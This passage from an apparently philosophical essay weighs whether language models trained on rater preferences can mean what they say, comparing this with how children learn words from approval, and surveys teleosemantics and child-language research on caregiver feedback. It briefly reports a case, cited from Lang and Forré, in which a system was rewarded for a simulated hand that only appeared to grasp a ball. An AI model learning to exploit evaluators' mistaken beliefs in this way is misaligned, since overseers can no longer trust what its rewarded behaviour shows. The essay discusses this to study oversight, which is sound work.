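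Suppose the girl's visual system goes into one state for dogs and another for foxes. She usually gets licked when she reaches out in the first state, and sometimes gets bitten when she reaches out in the second. Learning then strengthens the link between the first state and reaching out, because of what that state indicates. This gives the state the function of indicating dogs. If a fox sets it off at dusk, the state misrepresents the fox, even if everyone in the garden agrees that the animal is a dog.

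Dretske's account alone gives no reason to favour bites over praise. A father's "Yes, dog" could also recruit the girl's state for dogs, and if he is nearly always right, it would do so because the state indicates dogs. But if he regularly calls some foxes dogs, praise will reinforce whichever of her states best matches what he calls a dog. What a state comes to indicate depends on which results the learning process responds to.

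Millikan's account makes this dependence easier to see. It distinguishes whatever produces a signal from the consumer, which is whatever responds to it. Papineau explains the distinction in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When one monkey gives the eagle call, the others look up. Looking up protects them only if there is an eagle, so the call means that there is one, even if passing clouds cause most of the calls. The consumer can also be inside the same animal, as when one part of a monkey's brain produces a state and another part uses it to control movement. Papineau puts the general rule roughly as follows:

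If a consumer responds to a representation with some behaviour in order to achieve an end, then the representation stands for the condition that ensures the behaviour achieves that end.

For a child who reaches out to stroke an animal, E is contact with a friendly animal, and C is that the animal is a dog, or at least friendly. For a child who says "dog" only to win praise, E is praise, and C is that the adult believes the animal is a dog. In preference training, E is a high rating for "Warsaw", and C is that the rater believes Warsaw is the capital.

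Critics of preference training can use this result to answer the charge that they arbitrarily choose the cause nearest to the model. Papineau's rule depends on what makes behaviour succeed, not on what caused a state. The fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland may explain why the rater believes it, but the model's answer earns the rating only if the rater believes it, and would earn it even if the belief were false.

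A defender of parity can also use the monkey example. The monkey that calls need not look up itself, so a signal can get its content from what others do with it. Suppose a traveller who needs an embassy asks a chatbot for the capital of Poland and goes to the city it names. She will find the embassy there only if the answer was true. If travellers are consumers in Millikan's sense, their practical success could give the model's words content even though the model goes nowhere. But their success must also help to explain why the model answers as it does. In ordinary preference training, raters compare pairs of answers without travelling anywhere, so whether anyone found the embassy does not affect what the model learns.

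### Rewards built into the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a related contrast in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries things and repeats what brings reward. In an online discussion of Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he objected to another commenter's description of people training their children. Byrnes argued that evolution installs the reward function, which determines what counts as reward, inside the child's own brain, and that parents and friends are part of the child's training environment rather than its trainers.

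Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Suppose a company instead hires people, from beginners to experts, and the program learns only from games against them. The players affect what it learns, but it learns to beat them rather than to imitate or please them, sometimes with strategies that would never have occurred to them. If the players wanted it to play cautiously, they would have to wait for a cautious move and then lose on purpose. Even that would have no effect if the program was already certain to win. A rater who wants a chatbot to be more cautious only has to prefer the more cautious answer.

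Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, disputes the claim that people act as an AI's innate reward system. In the discussion below the post, Nora Belrose explains that the claim means developers directly update the system's circuitry. Belrose and Byrnes disagree about how easy AI will be to control, but Belrose's explanation fits the contrast Byrnes draws, since developers make the updates that a child's own brain makes in the child's case.

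In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes considers a child who enjoys defiant thoughts and whose parents praise obedience. The enjoyment follows exactly those thoughts, perhaps 3,000 times a day. The parents offer praise only a few times a day, can't see the thoughts, and may praise the child after bad behaviour they didn't notice. The child may not even like the praise. These numbers are illustrative. The evidence Byrnes cites concerns adult personality, which depends substantially on genes and apparently little on how people's parents raised them.

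Language is different because children grow up speaking the language of the people around them. Byrnes himself mentions regional accents, which people pick up in childhood and often keep. So the argument can't show that other people have little effect on a child's words, though it does show something about how they affect them. A thirsty child who says "milk" to an English speaker gets milk, and the drink rewards the child whether or not the adult is pleased with the word. The adult is part of the environment that determines whether the word works, as the Go players are for a move.

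Built-in rewards don't always keep a learner in touch with the world, either. Sam Marks, in the discussion under Byrnes's post, observes that many people become addicted, which looks like pursuing the reward signal rather than the things that normally produce it. Byrnes has since complicated his own contrast by arguing, in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, that the brain has a built-in "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when someone they care about seems pleased with them. He thinks it probably operates thousands of times a day, even when people are alone and imagining what their friends would think. If he is right, a child's brain values approval for its own sake, among other things. Parents still can't set that reward the way a developer sets a model's, but a child may sometimes have to choose between approval and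 the truth.

### A hundred dogs and foxes

Suppose a child meets 100 animals, of which 80 are dogs and 20 are foxes. The caregiver recognises all the dogs but mistakes 10 of the foxes for dogs, and approves of a word only if it matches what the caregiver believes. The child can get full approval by learning to say what the caregiver would say:

| What the child says | Times approved | Times correct |
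|---|---:|---:|
| What the caregiver would say | 100 | 90 |
| What the animal is | 90 | 100 |

A child who learns only from approval will settle on the first policy. This child says "dog" 90 times and is wrong about 10 of those animals, and further approval will not correct the mistakes.

The same thing happens in AI training. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to learn to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The people who judged it watched a video, and sometimes thought that the hand was grasping the ball when it was only in front of it. They rewarded the wrong behaviour. In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator cares about various features of what an AI does, and two sums can differ:

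actual value = sum of (how far each feature is present × how much the evaluator likes it)

feedback = sum of (how far the evaluator believes each feature is present × how much the evaluator likes it)

When the child calls one of the 10 foxes a dog, the feature "names the animal correctly" is absent, but the caregiver believes it is present. Lang and Forré propose working out what the evaluator believed had happened and treating the feedback as a judgment of that. If the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval shows that grasping is good. Similarly, a child who can see that the caregiver has mistaken a fox for a dog could take the approval as a sign that "dog" is the right word for dogs.

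To include practical success, suppose that a child who calls a fox "dog" also goes to pet it and gets bitten. Let a be the value of approval and b the harm from the bite. For each of the 10 foxes that the caregiver gets wrong, saying "dog" brings a net reward of a − b. Saying "fox" brings 0, because the child stays away and gets no approval. The true word brings the higher reward only if b is greater than a.

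If approval is worth 1 point and a bite loses the child 5, calling the 10 foxes "dog" loses 40 points in all, and the child does better to say "fox". If a bite loses only 0.5 points, saying "dog" gains 5 points in all, and the child does better to use the false word. The same is true if a bite loses 5 points but happens only one time in ten, because the expected loss per fox is again 0.5. Practical success therefore corrects a word only when mistakes do enough harm, often enough, to outweigh what the child gains by agreeing with other people.

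Even a painful bite helps only if the child can tell the animals apart. Suppose those 10 foxes look just like dogs to the child, who must then use one word for all 90 animals that the caregiver calls dogs. Leaving aside the pleasure of petting a dog, the total reward is 90a − 10b for saying "dog" and 0 for saying "fox". If b is less than 9a, the child does better to keep saying "dog" despite the bites. If b is greater than 9a, the child does better to call all 90 animals foxes, and will then be wrong about the 80 real dogs.

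In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau discusses a similar case, in which evolution might favour monkeys that give the eagle call at almost anything, because ignoring an eagle can be fatal while looking up for nothing wastes only a moment. He argues that the call would still mean "eagle", because it benefits the monkeys only when an eagle is there. If he is right, the frightened child's "fox" could still be about foxes. But then practical success would have given the word its meaning and also led the child to misapply it most of the time.

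The child can also call the fox a "dog" to please the caregiver but keep away from it, which gets the approval, a, and avoids the bite. The child does better this way than by either petting the fox or calling it a fox, however bad a bite would be. From the bite, the child then learns what to do about foxes but not what to call them. Success semantics would still count the child's belief about the animal as true, since the child acts like someone who takes it for a fox and says "dog" out of a desire to please.

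Practical success can affect how a child uses a word only if something depends on the word, as it often does when people talk to each other. If the child calls the fox a dog and a younger brother runs over to pet it, the brother suffers for the mistake and may not trust the child next time. A child who acts on other people's words also learns whose words are reliable. The asymmetry view is therefore more plausible for children who use words to get things done with other people than for children who only name things for praise.

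### Successful actions based on false beliefs

People often succeed by acting on false beliefs, so success does not guarantee that a belief is true. If the fox by the hedge is tame, the girl can mistake it for a dog and still stroke it safely, as she wanted. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets out for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey succeeds, but Papineau denies that its belief has served its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. He compares this to a case in which an insect's camouflage delights a child, whose laughter scares off a hungry bird, so that the camouflage saves the insect without hiding it.

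This is a reasonable account of occasional luck, but it is less helpful if the same luck occurs regularly. If nearly all the foxes in the neighbourhood are tame, stroking them will go well, and success will strengthen the girl's habit of treating foxes as dogs. The learning process can't distinguish between a success that came from being right and one that came despite a mistake, unless the two eventually lead to different results.

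Some beliefs may even be useful because they are false. Papineau supposes, without insisting on it, that overrating their own social standing makes people more enterprising. He answers that such a belief has two functions. One is to keep people's spirits up, which it does best by being false, and the other is to help them get what they want, which requires it to be true. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for a $100 prize, falsely believing that everyone admires them, will probably lose.

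The answer saves Papineau's theory, but a defender of the parity view can use it too. If one state can have both a comforting function and a truth-tracking one, then a model's state might have the functions of both pleasing raters and representing how things are. The critic would have to show that preference training gives the model's states only the function of pleasing raters.

### Which aspect of the animal the word picks out

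A child who sees a dog can't tell from that alone whether "dog" picks out the dog, its fur or any pet. This is the aspect problem again. Using the word for one purpose doesn't settle the matter either, as a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski shows. Imaginary creatures called kimu have one enemy, the snorf, which hunts them at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu notice red things and approach them. These kimu climb hills at dawn to see the red sunrise, and the snorf can't catch them because it is bad at climbing. If success fixes content, the state that red things produce in a kimu means something like "no snorf here". Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu are seeing red and may never have seen a snorf.

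Papineau replies that the absurdity comes from imagining the kimu with eyes like ours, which serve many purposes. If they also used the same state to find apples and avoid blood, only redness would explain all their successes, and the state would mean "red". Children do use vision for many purposes. A child who only stroked dogs might mean "friendly animal" by "dog", but one who also feeds them, throws sticks for them and looks for their paw prints has reason to separate dogs from friendly cats.

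Even so, it may be unclear how far the word "dog" extends. A child can see that a wolf differs from a poodle and discover that the two behave differently, but this doesn't show whether English speakers call a wolf a dog. Other people's responses settle that, because the question is about how they use the word. The asymmetry view therefore still has to give approval a role in word learning.

### Words that no action tests

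Many words give children much less to see or handle. Small numbers are an exception. A child who shares 12 sweets among four friends and gives each friend four will run out before the last one gets any. But nothing a child does will go wrong because of a false belief about whether there is a largest prime number.

Germs have practical effects, but these hardly test whether a child understands the word. A child who washes their hands because of germs may stay healthy, but so may one who thinks germs are a kind of invisible dirt. Illness also comes days later, if at all, and can have other causes, so children normally have to rely on adults to tell them whether germs were involved.

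Beliefs about history are an even harder case for the asymmetry view. Ramsey's own example was the belief that Caesar was murdered. One could invent a desire whose fulfilment depends on it, such as a wish to win a bet, but whoever settled the bet would do so by consulting books. A child at school is most likely to act on the belief by answering a question in a lesson. The answer succeeds if the teacher believes it, which puts the child in much the same position as a model in preference training.

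A defender of the asymmetry view can answer that people build such thoughts out of words they have tested elsewhere. Papineau draws a parallel with bees, which dance to show other bees where nectar is. A dance can have a meaning even if no bee has performed it before, because evolution selected the whole system of directions and distances. "Caesar was murdered" may similarly get its meaning from simpler concepts and ways of combining them. A child who has seen men and knives, and knows what it is to be hurt, would already have some of those concepts.

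This answer goes well beyond what success semantics shows about chickens or throwing a ball. It needs an account of how a word such as "man" stays connected to the men a child has met when the child uses it for someone who died two thousand years ago. It also makes the difference between children and models depend on a fairly small number of early words, and on whether children learned those words from the things themselves or from the facial expressions of the adults teaching them.

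## What caregivers respond to, and how much word learning needs it

According to the tu quoque reply, children learn words from other people's approval. A philosopher could make up the examples so far, such as Quine's learner of "red" and the girl in the garden, without observing any children. But psychologists have recorded parents and children talking at home since the 1960s, and the recordings contain evidence of what parents approve of and how often. Most of this research is about grammar, but only corrections of naming bear directly on what the child's words are about. A parent who answers "daddy house" with "Daddy's house" is correcting grammar, while one who answers "orange" with "That's an apple" is correcting naming.

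### Approval for true remarks

The psychologist Roger Brown and his colleagues recorded three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, over many months. In *Derivational complexity and order of acquisition in child speech*, Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) used these recordings to test the idea that parents teach grammar by approving well-formed sentences. They compared children's remarks that parents had answered with approval, such as "That's right", with those that parents had answered with disapproval, such as "No". The approved remarks were no more grammatical than the others.

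The mothers' responses depended on whether the remark was true. Eve said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", and her mother answered "That's right." Sarah called a building the animal farmhouse in a grammatical sentence, and her mother disagreed because it was a lighthouse. Adam's mother corrected him when he got the day of a television programme wrong. Brown and colleagues found it mildly paradoxical that parents who train children in this way raise adults whose speech is "highly grammatical but not notably truthful".

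Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, repeated the comparison with 40 mothers and their children, ten pairs in each of four age groups from two to five years. They got the same result for explicit approval and disapproval.

Linguists who thought that feedback contributes little to a child's grammar long relied on Brown and Hanlon's finding that parents overlook grammar and approve of what is true. But the parity view needs approval to teach children what words apply to, and the finding supports it on that question. These parents are doing what Coelho Mollo and Millière hope raters will do when a company tells them to prefer accurate answers.

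The finding does not settle the critic's objection, though, because a transcript records only what the mother thought was true. People are rarely wrong about toys and furniture in front of them, so the mother's beliefs nearly always match the facts, and these recordings can't show which of the two her approval depends on. In a transcript, the father who mistakes a fox for a dog would look just like Sarah's mother correcting "farmhouse".

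Correcting a remark also doesn't always correct a child's understanding of a word. Adam may have understood "Tuesday" and been wrong only about the television schedule. Sarah might not have known the word "lighthouse", or might have known it and not looked closely at the building. Her mother's answer taught her the word only if she didn't already know it.

### How often parents approve and correct

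*Feedback to first language learners* (Demetras, Post and Snow, 1986) examined four American mothers' replies to their two-year-olds during play and meals. The researchers counted only responses to what the child had said, and excluded praise for behaviour, such as "good" for doing something well. On average, about 15 per cent of the mothers' immediate replies expressed approval and 3 per cent expressed correction. One mother made no explicit corrections in the session.

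Nearly all this explicit feedback concerned the meaning or truth of the child's remark, as Brown and Hanlon had found. The one exception was a mother's approval when her child said "please". Some corrections concerned how children named or described things in view. For example, when a boy called Alex said "orange juice", his mother answered "No. That one's not orange."

Even at a rate of 3 per cent, corrections of naming could add up, because two-year-olds talk a great deal. A child who makes 1,000 remarks a day would hear 30 corrections a day, or about 11,000 a year. But the four mothers were all college-educated and middle-class, and each child was a first-born, so other children may hear far fewer.

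Approval looks much more common if it includes simply accepting what a child says. About half of the mothers' replies continued the conversation or started a new topic, without repeating or questioning the child's words. Demetras and colleagues call these replies "move-ons" and suggest that they work as implicit approval. If a child says "firetruck" and the mother says "There it goes", the child can infer that the mother understood and didn't object.

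This wider sense of approval makes the claim that approval trains children's words easier to defend, but also weaker. "There it goes" is evidence that "firetruck" was the right word only if the mother would have objected to a wrong one. A mother who is busy cooking might say the same thing if the child called a bus a firetruck.

A further quarter of the replies asked the child to clarify something. These questions followed ungrammatical remarks more often than grammatical ones, which gives children some information about grammar that Brown and Hanlon's analysis had missed. But six adult judges with a transcript could not reliably decide whether such questions came from a problem with the child's meaning, grammar or purpose. For example, when a boy called Ben said "hat", his mother asked "She has a hat on?" A two-year-old presumably can't always tell what the problem is either. One mother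 also asked for clarification after 28 per cent of her daughter's well-formed remarks.

### Reformulating what a child says

Adults often respond to a child's mistake by saying correctly what the child meant, without calling it a mistake. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found an early sign of this in mothers of two-year-olds, who were more likely to repeat ungrammatical sentences than grammatical ones. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, examined recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults reformulated mistaken remarks more often than they repeated correct ones. They reformulated mistakes in pronunciation, word endings, word order and word choice at similar rates.

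The last of these matters most for reference, because an adult who reformulates a child's wrong word supplies the right one. A rating in preference training records which answer the rater preferred, but not what a better answer would have been.

The children seemed to notice reformulations. They often repeated the corrected part in their next turn, and sometimes rejected a reformulation when the adult had misunderstood them. A child who says "no" to an adult's version is comparing it with what they meant, so the child doesn't automatically accept the adult's wording as correct.

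It is less clear whether such exchanges have lasting effects. Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, went back to the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah. In more than 9,000 uses of nouns such as "cat", which need a word like "a" or "the" before them, the children left that word out nearly half the time. If adults' reformulations work as corrections, a child who hears many of them should make fewer of these mistakes in the following weeks. But Morgan and colleagues found that more reformulations went with fewer grammatical sentences later on, both for these nouns and for questions such as "What that can do?"

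This counts against the idea that reformulations worked as corrections, though it doesn't mean that they made the children's grammar worse, since adults may reformulate more when a child is having trouble. Part of the difficulty is that parents also reformulate grammatical sentences, so a reformulation doesn't clearly signal an error. A parent may answer "He turned the light on" with "Yes, he turned on the light". The psychologist Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that with feedback this unreliable, a child would have to repeat a sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure that it was ungrammatical.

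These doubts apply much less to naming. When a child calls an apple an "orange" and a caregiver says "That's an apple", the caregiver openly disagrees. The child then has a new word, an object to look at and a reason to think the old word was wrong. So the long dispute about grammar is not a good reason to doubt that correction can teach children what to call things.

### The leopard and the kitty cat

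Parents sometimes approve of names they know are wrong by adult standards. Mervis and Mervis (1982), in *Leopards Are Kitty-Cats*, compared the names mothers used for toys when talking to their thirteen-month-old children with the names they used when talking to adults. Mothers who knew what a leopard was would call a toy leopard a "kitty cat" when talking to the child.

The father in the garden approved of a false name because he was mistaken. These mothers knew the name was wrong and used or accepted it anyway, probably because it suited what they thought the child could understand. A critic can therefore argue that parental approval is even further from the truth than the objection implies. The objection depends on people approving of what they believe, but these mothers approved of a name they would correct if another adult used it.

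But "kitty" might have a wider meaning when mother and child talk to each other. When Davidson was three, his mother understood him, although nobody else spoke as he did. If mother and child both use "kitty" for any catlike animal, a child who calls a leopard "kitty" has said something true in the language they share. The child will later have to learn how other people use the word, but will not have to discover that leopards aren't house cats.

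How children narrow the word could help show how much approval contributes. Skinner expected parents to reward anything vaguely like the right response at first and to insist on closer matches later. The mothers' tolerance fits the first stage. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that feedback also changes as children grow. It finds that caregivers adapt how they affirm and reformulate children's questions and answers, though it concerns how children hold a conversation and not how they name things.

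In an experiment, Banigan and Mervis (1988) introduced two-year-olds to the adult names of objects that the children had been calling by a broader name. It helped if the adult demonstrated something that set the object apart, instead of only naming it. This suggests that children stop calling leopards "kitty" partly because someone gives them another word and draws their attention to a difference they can perceive, and that the adult does not need to start disapproving of "kitty".

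A child who calls a horse "dog" may still know what "dog" means. Thomson and Chapman reported in 1977 that some young children who called other animals "dog" would pick out the dog when asked. These children may have used "dog" for a horse because they had no better word. If so, approval of this broad use affects the child's understanding of the word less than the child's speech would suggest.

### Words learned from one child's recordings

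If children can learn words without approval, their words don't depend on it. No one could ethically raise a child without approval, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a neural network on video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore from the age of six months to about two years. The 61 hours of video covered around 1 per cent of the time he was awake.

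The network received still images from the video together with written versions of what people were saying at the time. It turned each image and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training made these lists more alike when the image and the utterance had occurred together. If s(i, u) is the similarity between image i and utterance u, then, leaving out a scaling constant, the network's estimate that u is the one that went with i is:

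P(u given i) = e^s(i, u) / (sum of e^s(i, v) over all the utterances v in the comparison)

Training raised this number for the real pairs. Nobody rated the network's answers, and it could not produce any words for someone to approve of.

Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and tested which of four images it matched to the word. It chose correctly about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A version trained on mismatched images and utterances did no better than guessing. With photographs of objects from outside the child's home, the original network chose correctly about 35 per cent of the time, so it had learned to match words to unfamiliar examples only a little better than by guessing.

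This is good evidence that a learner can connect some words with visible things just because the words and the things tend to occur together. The network did well only on a small set of such words, so the result doesn't cover everything a child learns. The network needed no approval, but it benefited from adults' attention to the child, because the recordings came from a home where adults talked to him about what he was looking at.

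The result also supports critics of preference training less than it first seems to. If the child's parents had regularly called foxes "dog", training would have connected images of foxes with the word "dog". A learner that gets no approval can therefore still depend on what other people believe, because it learns from the names they use. But it could still use the images to tell foxes from dogs, as the girl could by looking.

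Applying the theory of selected function also gives a mixed result. Training kept the network's internal states because they helped it match images with words, which connects those states to visible things in a way that ratings of text don't. But training counted a match as correct if somebody had said the word at that moment, whether or not the word was true of what the camera recorded.

### A blind child's word for looking

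Landau and Gleitman (1985), in *Language and Experience*, studied children who had been blind from very early in life. One of them, Kelli, used "look" and "see" by about age three. When an adult told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. When the adult said she could touch a table but not look at it, she only tapped or stroked it. If she was then allowed to look, she explored it thoroughly with her hands. She also understood that her mother could see things without touching them.

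Kelli was blind, so she could not have learned "see" from the experience sighted people have when they use it. Landau and Gleitman argued that she got much of its meaning from the sentences people used it in. This supports the parity view because it shows that a learner can make sense of a word without the sense that seems most relevant to it. Anyone who thinks models can't have words about the visible world merely because they can't see has to explain why Kelli could.

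But Kelli had more than sentences to learn from. When she used "look" about herself, she meant exploring things with her hands, which was how she learned about her surroundings. She had a perceptual activity of her own that the word could name, and she shared a world of tables and toys with the people who talked to her, while a model trained on text has neither. The case is therefore better evidence that word learning requires some contact with the world than that it requires sight.

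It also doesn't show that Kelli learned "look" without approval. Her family presumably responded to her words as other families do, and the experiments tested what she understood, not how much correction she had received. Approval could have helped her learn the word, though praise alone would hardly explain why she distinguished touching a table from exploring it.

### Children whom adults rarely address

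In some communities, adults say little to small children. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, recorded ten children under about three years old in southern Mexico, each for most of a day. People spoke directly to the children for an average of roughly 3.6 minutes an hour, and the children heard much more talk between other people. Even so, the children began to babble, say single words and combine words at about the ages researchers expect from studies elsewhere.

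The recordings put an upper limit on how much spoken approval these children could have received, because praising or correcting a child aloud means speaking to that child. If explicit approval and correction had made up a sixth of the speech to them, close to the share of replies in the American families, they would have heard about 36 seconds of it an hour. That is enough for a few well-timed corrections, but hardly enough for the patient training that behaviourists described.

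Adults can approve without speaking, by nodding or by handing over what a child asks for. Speech to the children came in bursts, during which the rate was nearly four times the average, so they may have got a lot from short periods of conversation. The age at which a child says a first word is also a coarse measure, because it does not show whether the child applies the word to the right things or how many words the child knows a year later. The study is strong evidence that children don't need constant approval to start talking, but much weaker evidence about whether they could learn what words refer to without any approval.

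An experiment by Horst and Samuelson (2008), described in *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding*, suggests that some help matters when toddlers learn words. Children aged 24 months saw two familiar objects and a new one. When the experimenter asked for something by an unfamiliar name, they picked the new object more than 70 per cent of the time. They could do this by assuming that an unfamiliar word names the unfamiliar thing. But five minutes later, children who had received no feedback did no better than chance at picking out the same object from among other recently introduced ones.

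The children remembered better in a version of the experiment with feedback, but that feedback included more than approval. The experimenter held up the right object, pointed to it and named it again. Seeing the object again while hearing its name would have helped even a child who didn't care whether the experimenter was pleased, so the result doesn't clearly support the parity view. A test of what approval adds would have to compare this feedback with a smile or a "Yes!" without the naming or pointing.

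### Training small models on caregivers' responses

Nobody can give one child only praise and another only clarification questions for several years, so some researchers have done this with small language models instead. In an example from Fourtassi's *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, a child says "Need some milk", a caregiver says "Hm?" and the child says "I need some milk." The "Hm?" might discourage sentences that leave out the subject, even though it doesn't explain what was wrong.

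*Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, by Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi, tests this idea with much the same method as RLHF. They first trained language models on speech to children. They then used real conversations to build a reward model that scored utterances by how likely caregivers would be to ask for clarification, and trained the language models on those scores. The models' utterances became more grammatical, but the models did no better on standard tests of grammar.

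Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used the same approach to compare four features of caregivers' replies: how far they reused the child's sentence structure (as when "I eat" gets the reply "Mommy eats too"), how closely they kept to the child's meaning, how much warmth and approval they expressed, and whether they acknowledged the child's remark or asked for clarification. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each feature, then measured how likely the language model was to produce a grammatical utterance. The table gives the change in percentage points from before the model received any rewards.

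| What the reward was based on | After 1 million words of pretraining | After 10 million words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not asking for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging the remark ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Warmth and approval | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Keeping to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The gain from acknowledgements was too small to distinguish from chance. So the two rewards closest to everyday approval, a "yeah" and a warm response, either had no measurable effect on grammar or made it slightly worse. This fits Brown and Hanlon's finding that mothers readily approved of ungrammatical sentences. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward for replies that keep to the child's meaning did worst because caregivers stay close to that meaning when they reformulate a mistake. A model rewarded for prompting such replies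 may learn to make the mistakes.

Reusing sentence structure probably helped because caregivers speak grammatically, so they are more likely to reuse a child's structure if it was already grammatical. This makes the reuse useful evidence about grammar, even though it isn't approval and caregivers may not intend to teach anything.

As with clarification questions, none of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved the models' scores on standard grammar tests. These tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They may cover the wrong mistakes, since Fourtassi reports that at least 40 per cent of children's errors involve leaving out a required word or ending, which the tests mostly don't cover. It is also possible that the models learned to prefer safe sentences without learning any more grammar.

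None of this can show whether a model learned what a word refers to, because the reward models predict the caregiver's response from the child's utterance alone, without the scene. If one child says "That is a duck" about a duck and another says it about a chicken, the reward model has to give both the same score, though a real mother would approve of the first and correct the second. The rewards therefore leave out what Brown and Hanlon discovered about parental approval, which is that it depends on whether the child's statement is true. After training, one of the models produced "i am a monkey", which counted as a success because the sentence was grammatical.

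Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, rewarded a model for getting information across instead of for pleasing anyone. One model, the speaker, read a passage and wrote a summary. Another, the listener, read only the summary and answered a question about the passage. The speaker's score depended on how well that answer matched the recorded one and on how long the summary was:

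score = (1 − λ) × (match with the recorded answer) − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily length counts. This measure is closer to practical success than to approval, because a fluent summary scores poorly if it leads the listener to the wrong answer.

The speaker learned to score higher, but not by improving its grammar. When length didn't matter, its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70 per cent of it. When length counted heavily, it dropped small words such as "the", as people did in telegrams. Stöpler and colleagues also tried to train a model this way almost from the start, but it ended up producing nonsense. They had limited computing power and trained for only 240 steps, so the failure may be due more to the set-up than to communication as a way to learn. The speaker succeeded only in passing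 on a text, and nothing in the experiment connected the word "duck" with ducks.

Rewards can have much larger effects on other abilities. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a larger language model rate a small model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this training improved the ratings as much as 410 million more words of ordinary pretraining. Most of the small model's scores on language tests hardly changed, although its score for keeping track of what had happened to things in a text rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. As in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model that gave the rewards also supplied the main measure of success. Approval also need not follow truth here, because a story can be good without being true.

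Xu and colleagues themselves point out that children usually want to be understood in order to get something else, such as water. A text-only simulation can't provide such things. In *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models*, Najnin and Banerjee (2018) had an artificial learner connect words with objects it could see. But its rewards were based on an assumption that new words go with new objects, not on a caregiver's approval. Research still lacks a simulation in which the learner sees a scene, names something in it, and gets approval from a caregiver who is looking at the same scene and is sometimes mistaken.

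### How far approval explains word learning

The claim that approval is evidence of correct naming is well supported, at least for the families in these studies. Mothers' explicit approval nearly always concerned meaning or truth, and a mother can reliably judge whether something on the kitchen table is an apple. The leopard is a fairly harmless exception, since a child can learn the narrower use later.

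How much children learn because of approval is less certain. The clearest effects are on how they sound. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, which defends a larger role for reward in learning to talk, cites an experiment in which ten minutes of social responses dramatically changed the sounds infants made. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi found, in a large collection of recorded conversations, that caregivers' prompt replies and clarification questions helped children produce intelligible speech. A child who learns to say "ball" clearly because people respond to it has learned from approval, but may already have known what balls are called.

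At most, the evidence supports the claim that approval helps some children learn some words, usually together with a repeated name, a pointing finger or an object in view. The head-camera study makes it likely that a learner can connect at least a few words with things without any approval, and the Tseltal recordings suggest that children don't need much of it. Neither shows that children could learn words without other people, because in both cases the learner relied on people who used the words.

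This is a problem for the tu quoque reply. If the girl learned "fox" mainly by hearing the word while looking at foxes, a critic can answer the defensive form by saying that approval did not train her use of the word in the relevant sense, so she is not a counterexample. The positive form has a bigger problem. It depends on approval having connected the word with foxes, and no study discussed here isolates approval as the cause of such a connection.

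A defender of parity between children and models can respond that models don't learn most of their words from approval either, but from pretraining. On this view, both learn mainly from how other people use words, and approval adjusts the result. This comparison is better than the one between praise and ratings, and it fits the evidence about children. But it shifts the argument from approval to whether it matters that a child hears "fox" as a fox crosses the lawn, whereas a model learns the word from the text around it.

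## Whether children hold to what they see when others disagree

If children can check what other people say against what they see, then some children who see a fox and hear "No, dog" should keep saying "fox", or say "dog" to please the adult but still treat the animal as a fox. If they can't, they should come to accept whatever the adults accept. Psychologists have tested this by having adults or other children say false things about pictures, lines and hidden toys. In most of these experiments nobody praises or corrects the child's own words, so they test the influence of other people's agreement more than the influence of approval. The experiments can still show whether a child distinguishes what others accept from what is true.

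### Infants and toddlers who hear a wrong name

Infants notice wrong names before they can say much. *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments* (Corriveau and Harris, 2010) summarises a 2003 study in which Koenig and Echols showed 16-month-olds pictures of familiar things while a speaker named them. When the speaker called a shoe a shoe, the infants generally turned to look at it. When the speaker called it a cup, they tended to stare at the speaker and often said the right name instead of repeating the wrong one.

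The infants looked at the speaker, which suggests that they connected the mismatch with the person who had made it. The staring alone could have a simpler cause, since a learner that knew only which words usually accompany which sights, like the neural network trained on one child's head-camera video, would also detect that "cup" doesn't match a picture of a shoe.

Tripp, Feldman and Idsardi (2021), in *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning*, develop this idea in a mathematical model of the same experiment, in which some of the names came from an audio speaker instead of a person. The model assumes that infants expect some kinds of speaker to know the words better than others. Speakers who know the words always mean to use the right one, and the rest do so only some of the time. In simplified form:

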